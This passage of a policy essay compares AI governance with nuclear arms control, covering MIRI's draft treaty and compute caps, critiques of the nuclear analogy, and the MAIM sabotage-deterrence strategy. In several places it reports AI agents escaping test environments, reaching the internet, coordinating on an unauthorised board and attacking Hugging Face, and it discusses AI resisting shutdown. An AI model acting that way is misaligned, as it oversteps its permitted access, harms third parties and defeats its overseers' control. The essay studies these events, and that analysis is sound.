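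The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, and it wants those leading AI development to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. An earlier draft by other writers, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the newer draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

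Scher and colleagues accept much of McGinnis's argument. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They agree that only a global halt would work, but they think compute makes such a halt enforceable.

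The draft sets these limits, all of them open to negotiation:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
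| Owning a chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in monitored facilities |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. The rule on clusters is stricter than registration because it requires owners to move the chips to a place where inspectors can watch them.

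Scher and colleagues set a low limit on training compute because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek R1 used roughly four times that amount, and by 2025 about 30 models had used more than ten times the limit.

The limits on training and on hardware support each other. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so anyone who wanted to break the ban quickly would have to assemble a bigger cluster and hide it. The hardware limit protects the lower threshold much less, since the same 16 chips could pass 10²² FLOP in a little over a week.

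A fixed limit on training compute would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes a hundred times the permitted compute to train could be trained within the limit in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts research too, including work on more efficient training methods and chips. This comes very close to Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, though the draft names the fields and exempts narrow applications. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research but see no way around it.

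The agreement would treat non-members much more harshly than the NPT does. Members would deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and could add sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If those measures failed and there was credible evidence that a country was working towards superintelligence, the draft would permit targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities. The attackers would have to explain themselves publicly, limit the harm to others, and stop when the work stopped. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

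Scher and colleagues justify this severity on the grounds that they can accept very little failure. The NPT gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states even though four more states got the bomb. In their view, a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be comparable to a large nuclear war. By that standard, the nuclear record would count as a failure, even though it looks good compared with the forecasts of 1963.

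Advocates of restraint can cite past agreements that limited powerful states. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships, then the main measure of sea power. This is evidence against the claim that major powers limit only weapons they can spare. However, the treaty let each of them keep a fleet, and Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows that a measure can be adopted, not that it will work.

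The governing council is a weaker point. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree before inspectors could visit a suspected site at short notice, so either could block a search of its own territory. A refusal would itself be a warning, and under the draft both governments would keep watching each other with their own intelligence services. But a threat of force, which might sway a small country that refused to join, would be far less credible against the United States or China.

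### Restraint out of self-interest

McGinnis expected the military and commercial gains from AI to tempt every party to defect. MIRI accepts that AI brings benefits and that states fear falling behind, but it argues that superintelligence nobody can control would benefit no one, including the country that built it. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argues that even an American project that won the race would not keep its advantage, because the advanced models would end up with the power.

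A government can keep a nuclear bomb in a bunker for decades and get some security from it, so it gives up something of value when it disarms. But a government that declines to build an AI that would escape its control gives up nothing it could have kept. Even a completely selfish government would have a reason to stop, and to help stop others. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, therefore presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

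Vinge also thought a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool, yet he expected governments to race to build one. These views are compatible because a government may want to avoid the last step and still benefit from every step before it, and nobody knows which step is the last. The draft therefore bans activity well short of superintelligence. The self-interest argument is somewhat weaker there, because a country that trained a model slightly above the ceiling would probably benefit.

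The argument also depends on what rivals do. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the AI race because he believed it would happen without him. Staying out does not make a country safe if somebody else is going to build the dangerous system anyway, so its leaders may prefer to risk building their own. Game theorists would call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint but races if it expects the other to race. Self-interest can support such an agreement, but only if each government has good reason to think its rivals are keeping it.

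### Governments that do not believe in the danger

Governments will act on this argument only if they believe it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. A government confident that it could control its own systems would think that signing the draft meant giving up a prize. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the agreement under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026, and they still wrote that the political will did not exist.

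Supporters of restraint argue that leaders would act if they understood the risk, even without being certain of it. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to justify action, since governments routinely guard against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. MIRI adds that political will often appears suddenly, and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could produce it.

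The first part of this answer is less secure than the second. Two leaders who both accept a figure of 10 per cent might still disagree about what to do. One might refuse to take the risk, while the other might think a rival's victory was nearly as bad as extinction and much more likely.

Scher and colleagues also hope to win over people who worry more about mass unemployment, terrorism or war than about losing control of AI. This may gain them support, but these dangers do not give the leaders the same selfish reason to stop. A government that fears terrorists with powerful models can keep such models from them while it goes on building its own, as NPT+ would allow.

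MIRI suggests beginning with steps that doubters could accept. The United States and China could promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each could start tracking the chips on its own territory. Later they could warn each other of large training runs and jointly test ways of checking compliance with limits. These steps would build a capacity that MIRI calls an "off switch". MIRI thinks governments could support having one before they agreed on whether to use it. These preparations would shorten the delay between an alarm and a treaty.

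The norm against nuclear weapons followed Hiroshima, and controls were tightened after India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Each of these events left governments able to respond. MIRI cautions that there may be no such warning with AI. Its plan therefore depends either on an accident serious enough to persuade governments but small enough to survive, or on leaders willing to act before one happens.

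## The case that AI is too unlike the bomb for the comparison to guide policy

McGinnis and MIRI disagree about whether governments could keep an agreement to stop developing AI, but both reason partly from nuclear weapons. Other writers think the comparison is too weak to guide policy in either direction. People have used it to support opposite policies. OpenAI's founders drew on it to propose an international inspectorate, whereas in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. A few months later, the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2," as the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026).

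### What an old bomb is worth

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology call the comparison conceptually flawed in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it needs no ingredient governments can reliably withhold, and that its strategic value grows gradually.

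Even a crude nuclear weapon of 1950s design could destroy a city today, so a state that builds one changes how every other state has to treat it. Horowitz and Kahn call the bomb's value binary, since a state either has it or lacks it. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much the difference matters. AI is more like the combustion engine or the machine gun, whose value depends on how well it performs. A language model from 2019 would be of little use to an army today.

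Nonproliferation requires a threshold that governments can enforce. Almost every country already has some AI, so governments that wanted to stop its spread would have to pick a level of performance and defend that choice as ordinary systems improved. Because AI capability comes in degrees, there is also less reason to share McGinnis's fear of hold-out states. North Korea's first bomb changed its position immediately, but a North Korean model two years behind the best would probably change it much less.

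The contrast is less clear for countries already ahead. Once each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, further warheads added little. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, write that AI is unusual partly because its advantages don't level off in this way. A leading country may therefore find it harder to stop improving its AI than to stop adding warheads, even if no single improvement matters much.

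In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn wrote that AI is "not a weapon at all". They observed that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and that the bomb is the atom's most important geopolitical application. By contrast, they expected most AI to serve commerce, and most military AI to do things like help officers make decisions. In July 2026, as Gibbons recounts, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information for their task. Nobody had built these agents as weapons, so the episode supports the claim that AI weapons aren't a separate class of object, but it also makes that claim much less reassuring.

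### Chips, uranium and falling costs

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. For AI, the closest equivalent is advanced chips. Nvidia dominates their design, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls delay the technology's spread but cannot prevent it.

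Klyman and Piliero are less dismissive of the analogy. They think it gets only one important thing right, which is the need for scarce physical inputs. Nobody can train an advanced model without the chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. They too reject nuclear governance as a model, but they think governments could limit who builds the most advanced systems.

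Horowitz and Kahn also overstate how exclusive the bomb's ingredients are, since even Pakistan and North Korea produced them. Nuclear export controls also delayed proliferation, but by decades, so the two cases differ mainly in how long the delay lasts.

Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why the delay may be short for AI. She imagines a world in which engineers keep finding ways to build a small nuclear weapon with less uranium and less enrichment. Inspectors would at first have to watch only large stocks and advanced plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Their work would become more invasive and less effective every year. AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology did not. Toner writes that a task that needs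 a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

This matters much more for some policies than for others. To stop terrorists from getting a model that could help a novice make smallpox, a government has to keep a fixed ability out of reach forever while the cost of that ability collapses. Limiting who builds the most advanced systems is easier, because the cost of those systems keeps rising. Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping somebody with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting the number of clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips.

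To address misuse, she proposes that governments treat the time before an AI ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". They could use it to fix the security of power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She favours modest delays in publishing models, which lengthen the buffer. She does not claim that adaptation would work against an AI system that escaped human control.

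Toner's argument most weakens the policy closest to the NPT, that of keeping dangerous abilities from those who lack them. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this policy had the strongest precedent. The argument is less of a problem for a cap or halt at the frontier, although either would have to tighten as algorithms improved, which is why MIRI's draft restricts algorithm research.

### Civil and military uses

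Klyman and Piliero think nonproliferation was much easier because nuclear technology has a fairly sharp line between peaceful and military work. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, in which the partner receives fuel for light-water reactors and in return agrees not to enrich uranium. The partner can then generate electricity without taking the steps that lead to a bomb.

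People who make this case overstate how sharp the line is between civilian and military nuclear technology. France reprocesses spent fuel to make new fuel for power stations, though they say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. Still, inspectors can measure whether uranium contains 5 per cent uranium-235 or 90, and there is no comparable measurement for AI. The system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and the one that drafts a company's emails could write disinformation.

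The nuclear bargain is hard to copy for AI because no clear line separates safe capabilities from dangerous ones. A supplier that hands over a model good at chemistry cannot hold back the dangerous chemistry for long. According to Klyman and Piliero, people who have a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. NPT+ would come closer to the nuclear bargain by offering access to a model that stays on its owner's machines, since the owner can refuse some requests.

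### The two technologies compared

The table shows whether each feature makes restraint easier or harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Restraint on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, though better algorithms reduce the number needed | Somewhat harder |
| Ease of copying | Each warhead needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy them as a file | Much harder |
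| Civil value | Electricity, medicine and research | Uses in nearly every industry | Harder |
| Threshold or gradual effect | The first bomb changes a state's position | Value has so far risen with performance | Mixed: one violation matters less, but there is no natural line |
| Visible test | An explosion that outsiders can usually detect | Developers can test a model in private | Harder |
| Owner | Governments | Mostly companies | Mixed: companies want to sell, but governments can regulate them |
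| Danger to the owner | Accidents and enemy attack | Possibly the system itself | Easier, if the owner believes in the danger |

A visible nuclear test reveals to rivals that a state has the bomb and shows the public what the bomb can do. Israel, however, acquired nuclear weapons without an acknowledged test. The effect on the public may matter more than the signal to rivals. An essay in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika published in Russian, argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that models got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed officials in Washington, but they are remote from most people's lives and have not done large-scale harm. According to the essay, they are unlikely to create lasting pressure for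 oversight.

Private ownership sets AI apart from the bomb, but it is also a reason for concern. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. Gibbons contrasts AI companies, which make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models, with armies, which guard warheads so that nobody else can use them. The US Defense Department calls the practice of keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control "surety". Gibbons also worries that the heads of AI companies make decisions without a public mandate. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters elect the president and Congress can remove them.

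Private ownership of AI creates a powerful lobby against halting development, but it may make a halt easier to carry out. A government that had decided on a halt could change the law, and its companies would have to comply or move abroad. In nuclear disarmament, the state has to restrain itself, and no higher authority can force it to.

Danger to the owner is the only feature in the table that clearly favours restraint. It is the basis of MIRI's argument that even a selfish government has a reason to stop. Gibbons takes the Hugging Face attack as evidence that developers already struggle to keep their systems contained. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and organised themselves into teams. This was a real but limited loss of control. The argument from self-interest depends on a later system being able to resist shutdown, and the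 attack does not settle whether one could.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, thinks a long list of differences does not invalidate the analogy. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), she collected 43 English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that deal mainly with AI risk or governance and explicitly draw on the nuclear domain. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web, then found more through the reference lists of the texts she had kept.

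She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations about AI. These rules make sense for a survey of lessons, but they probably also excluded many short attacks on the analogy, so her sample leans towards writers who already thought nuclear history worth studying.

One group of studies covers the first years of the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program to build it. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope of keeping a secret lead. Zaidi and Dafoe thought secrecy could damage deliberation and trust. Grace, however, credited the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission research quiet with limited or ambiguous success. Boudreaux and colleagues judged that the Soviet Union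 rejected the 1946 American plan for international control as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They warned that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals.

Scholars of international security tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon, though armies may race to build AI weapons. Stafford and colleagues modelled AI competition as a mixture of an arms race and a race for a patent. In their model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending more on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

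The IAEA is a favourite model for new institutions, but most analyses that discuss it stress its limits as a model, including its trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of tracking software, the role of private companies and the lack of agreement about AI's dangers. Hatz finds more optimism in work on domestic regulation. Several authors would borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations, which require operators to show in advance that certain risks fall below a set level. Others look at how nuclear law assigns liability for a catastrophe, or how the industry reports accidents and near misses.

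Hatz reports disputes over secrecy, the IAEA as a model, and whether inspectors could verify an AI agreement, but she does not count how often the 43 works disagree. Much of the agreement she finds is about what would fail, and many authors reject copying any single institution.

Hatz concludes that most uses of the analogy don't require the two technologies to be alike. Researchers can use ideas from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, to say exactly how AI competition differs. Failures such as the 1946 plan serve as warnings. Radical ideas about AI also become easier to discuss because serious people once proposed something equally radical, giving an international body control of atomic energy.

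This answers the critics only in part. Horowitz and Kahn object mainly to borrowing institutions, and Hatz largely agrees that copying them directly won't work. But Horowitz and Kahn also complain that the analogy inflates expectations about how far governments can control the spread of models. Hatz counts it as a benefit that the analogy makes radical proposals respectable, but this could easily inflate those expectations. Someone who thinks an international monopoly on AI is impossible will see promoting one as a waste of effort.

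*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the comparison on more practical grounds. The paper relies on nuclear precedents partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence, and it openly puts clarity ahead of precision. That is a good reason to use the analogy to explain an idea, but not a reason to believe the idea.

Any lesson also depends on getting the nuclear record right. The Foreign Affairs essay, according to Minval Politika's version, argues that the analogy makes that record look better than it was. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their early weapons programs under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs partly because of the cost. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. These cases are evidence against giving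 treaties and inspectors most of the credit. They give less support to pessimists, because pressure can still lead a state to give up the bomb.

### Rules for use instead of rules for possession

The critics still want AI to be governed. Horowitz and Kahn would build on bodies that manage technologies many people already have, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Klyman and Piliero want agreements about how governments behave. They note that neither the United States nor China can stop the other from acquiring cyber weapons, but in 2015 the two governments promised not to use them to steal intellectual property. They also suggest that governments could announce large training runs in advance, as an American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea required each navy to do for dangerous manoeuvres.

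In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2024), Eoin McNamara says he thinks AI is too easy to replicate for a taboo alone to contain it. But he would still borrow the Cold War idea that one power can make a small concession and press its rivals to match it. He suggests the European Union might go first, since it has less of a military stake and is behind anyway.

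These proposals suit harms that come from how people use a finished system. They help less if the danger arises while a developer is still building or testing it, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. With advance notice of a training run, other governments would at least know that it was happening. Aviation standards rest on the assumption that people should have aircraft, and advocates of relinquishment dispute that assumption about the most advanced AI.

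### If superintelligence restores the threshold

The best reply to the critique starts from Horowitz and Kahn's own concession that a breakthrough in superintelligence could have a binary effect, by giving its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. The gradual rise they describe would then end in a jump, and the world would again be divided between those who had the technology and those who did not.

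They answer that superintelligence is an ambiguous and unproven idea, and that AI will have strategic value before anyone reaches it. The first point is fair, but a government doesn't need proof of such a threshold to worry about it, any more than the physicists of 1939 needed a working bomb. The second point shows that AI would still differ from the bomb, but AI's early value doesn't make the threshold less dangerous. If Vinge was right about the pull of each advance, that early value makes the threshold harder to avoid.

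This threshold would differ somewhat from the nuclear one, however. At least ten states, including South Africa, have built nuclear weapons, and even the most recent, North Korea, gained something by it. A threshold of that kind rewards every state that crosses it, whereas the claim about superintelligence is that only the first to reach it gains or, in MIRI's view, that nobody does. Whether an AI lead could last that long is a separate empirical question. If it could, MIRI would be right to take little comfort from the small number of nuclear states.

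So superintelligence would bring back one feature of the bomb, but the other differences would remain. Weights would still be easy to copy, and AI would still have enormous civil value. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that treating AI as if it threatened the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear arms race. A government convinced that coming second would be ruinous is more likely to take desperate risks, whether or not it is right.

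Vermeer's RAND Corporation report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), matches different kinds of AI to different models of governance. He thinks nuclear-style controls may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. AI that is dangerous but easy to get might need rules closer to those for genetic engineering, and AI that poses little risk could be governed like the internet. Today's largest training runs are reasonable candidates for nuclear-style controls by these criteria. If Toner is right about costs, though, the abilities they produce will move from Vermeer's first category to his second within a few years, and those controls will stop working.

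## The case for deterrence where agreement fails

Horowitz and Kahn called superintelligence an unproven idea, but Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take it seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They accept that the first state to build superintelligence might gain a decisive lead, and they share McGinnis's doubts about a treaty. But they expect rivals to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

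### Why a rival would interfere

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "strategic monopoly" for a decisive lead in AI. They think a state would most plausibly reach one through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. This is a version of the process I. J. Good described. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that any state could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that a recursion could turn a gap of months into one that nobody could close. The winner might then develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

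The winner could promise to behave well, but Hendrycks and Khoja think American assurances would not reassure Russia, for example. Such a government fears "trampling", the term *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses for the winner using its lead to threaten another country's survival. Oscar Delaney mentions one possible guarantee in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate. The United States could build a rule into its models that forbids them to help it overthrow foreign governments and requires them to block attempts to build a model without that rule. He thinks Washington may be reluctant to limit itself that much.

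Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the AI abilities that would trigger it and no government could check whether the others had stopped. That leaves threats, which a government can make without anyone else's consent.

### From spying to open attack

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project first has to learn where the project's computers are, how capable its models have become, and whether they have begun to do research without people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore put espionage at the bottom of their escalation ladder. Covert sabotage comes next, and might leave the rival with a disappointing model and no obvious explanation. They compare it with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges. If sabotage fails, the state can turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and in dire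 circumstances to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

The threat is supposed to deter because a government has less reason to fund a project that it expects others to wreck, and large AI projects are easy to wreck. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centres are enormous and give off too much heat to be buried easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that moving a project deep underground could raise its total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would then be extremely hard to enlarge.

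On this account, MAIM already exists, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. But without some shared understanding, governments might strike too early or misread each other. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain which activities would provoke them and how they would respond, and to open AI projects to some inspection. They also advise against fortifying projects in ways that rivals could see as drastic escalation.

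Under MAD, each superpower let the other keep building missiles and threatened to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, a state interferes before anyone has attacked it, to stop its rival from finishing the project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that MAIM therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't need to know who damaged its project, because the expectation of damage discourages it either way. They ask less of MAIM than MAD has achieved, hoping it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

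But sabotage is a much smaller penalty than nuclear retaliation. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observed that a state loses its AI program whether rivals sabotage the program or the state stops voluntarily. A government that sees a fair chance of evading sabotage may therefore prefer to try. Abecassis makes a similar objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*.

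Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on defence, and might choose less alarming methods once it knew which ones its rivals feared most. If it fortified itself and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Those steps matter because, if losing the project isn't a large enough penalty, the rest has to come from further up the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

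### Keeping AI from everyone else

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose nonproliferation aimed at terrorists and hold-out states, which they call "rogue actors". The great powers would keep their advanced AI but try to keep certain abilities out of other hands, such as expert help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They have a selfish reason to cooperate, because a terrorist's plague would threaten all of them and none of them has to fall behind the others to prevent it. Hatz notes that a third part of the strategy is for the United States to use AI to become more competitive.

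The plan relies on the usual tools of AI nonproliferation: export controls, secure model weights and limits on publishing them. It adds chips that can report their location. Developers would also build safeguards into their public models so that the models refuse dangerous requests and their owners can identify malicious users. If Toner is right about falling costs, these measures would mostly delay proliferation.

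The nonproliferation plan is also hard to combine with the deterrence plan. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain that security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to see inside and do damage. Delaney concludes that anyone who favours MAIM might want developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. The gap between what criminals and intelligence agencies can do may be too narrow for this, and AI could narrow it further by giving criminals the skills of a good state hacker.

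### Knowing when to act

In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters after the first Soviet nuclear test. Some officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point uses this episode to argue that governments will find the arrival of superintelligence much harder to recognise, because no filter will detect it and rivals may not know when an AI system has begun to improve itself recursively. Even people close to the system may take a long time to agree on what they have built.

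A racing state could exploit this uncertainty. Delaney describes how the United States might use "salami-slicing", adding computing power gradually so that no single step would be large enough to provoke China.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line. They think rivals would clearly have grounds to interfere if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing their successors with no human involvement. They add that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody has tested how destructive the attack would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The example is less reassuring when applied to AI. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, and the only doubt is how Washington would respond, but a rival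 may be unsure whether the AI development it fears has happened at all.

A rival may also have very little time to detect a recursion. Abecassis worried that one might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, which would leave plenty of time to interfere. In the same essay, they also warn that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" a recursion starts. Both can be true if "shortly" means several months. MAIM needs progress to be neither too fast nor too slow, as Delaney explains. If it is too fast, China won't notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get a decisive lead and China will have nothing to stop.

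Poor intelligence could also lead a state to attack too early. Rehman and colleagues raised this danger. Hendrycks and Khoja accept it but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, and they say that MAIM's inspections and warnings would reduce it. Inspections would help a nervous government see that a rival's project was harmless, but they would also reveal what to attack. The rival might therefore hesitate to open its best project to a government that had threatened to wreck it.

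Leaders may act on beliefs about AI that turn out to be false. In the Perry World House papers, Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI because planners could not rehearse a disarming attack in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or isolate its systems from computer networks. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe. A Chinese leader who wrongly expected an American first strike might still order an attack to prevent it.

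### Projects that rivals cannot reach

MAIM also depends on AI development staying where rivals can reach it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training across many sites will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier. Delaney notes, however, that compute is now very centralised and that hardening it would take a lot of time and money. A saboteur might not even need to destroy anything. If China merely claimed to have tampered with an American model, the United States might be afraid to rely on it in a war.

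*Against racing to AGI* describes a worse possibility than a project that no rival can attack. Defences against hackers and spies might improve while data centres remained exposed to missiles. States would then have lost the less escalatory ways to stop a rival's project and kept only the most dangerous ones.

Mueller gives nearly the opposite advice about fortification. In the Perry World House collection, he writes that a state can avert attacks on its AGI program by protecting it so that attacks look futile, threatening retaliation, or reassuring its rivals and offering them something. He and a RAND colleague develop the first approach further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026). They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying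 to win the race or slow it down.

The better advice depends partly on how frightened the rival is. A government that expects to lose some influence may give up when it sees a well-protected project, but one that expects to lose its independence may attack before the project is finished.

### The risk of war

Hendrycks and Khoja don't deny that sabotage could lead to war. They think the pursuit of total dominance is the original provocation and that a state threatening sabotage is defending itself. Few governments see it that way now, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

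Governments could also adopt a threat that works against MAIM. In a 2022 proposal that Hatz describes, Baum and colleagues suggested that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. A credible threat of this kind would deter the sabotage MAIM relies on. If both threats were in force and neither side quite believed the other, a cyberattack meant as a warning could start a much larger fight. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack on it may look more serious than the attacker intended. He expects China to begin with small actions, which would leave some time for negotiation.

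Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (2026), compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but each can frighten the other by making an accident more likely. The upper part of the MAIM ladder would have to work in much the same way. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

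Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that their critics need to compare MAIM with the alternatives. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage and in an American bid for dominance. They think loss of control over AI is less likely under mutual sabotage, because development would be slower.

Delaney has roughly estimated the odds for a case in which the United States leads and China tries to sabotage its work. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These figures are one analyst's guesses, and the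 second excludes the case in which the threat alone is enough and China never has to attack. Delaney treats whether such an arrangement would last for years as a separate question.

### Stalemate or sprint

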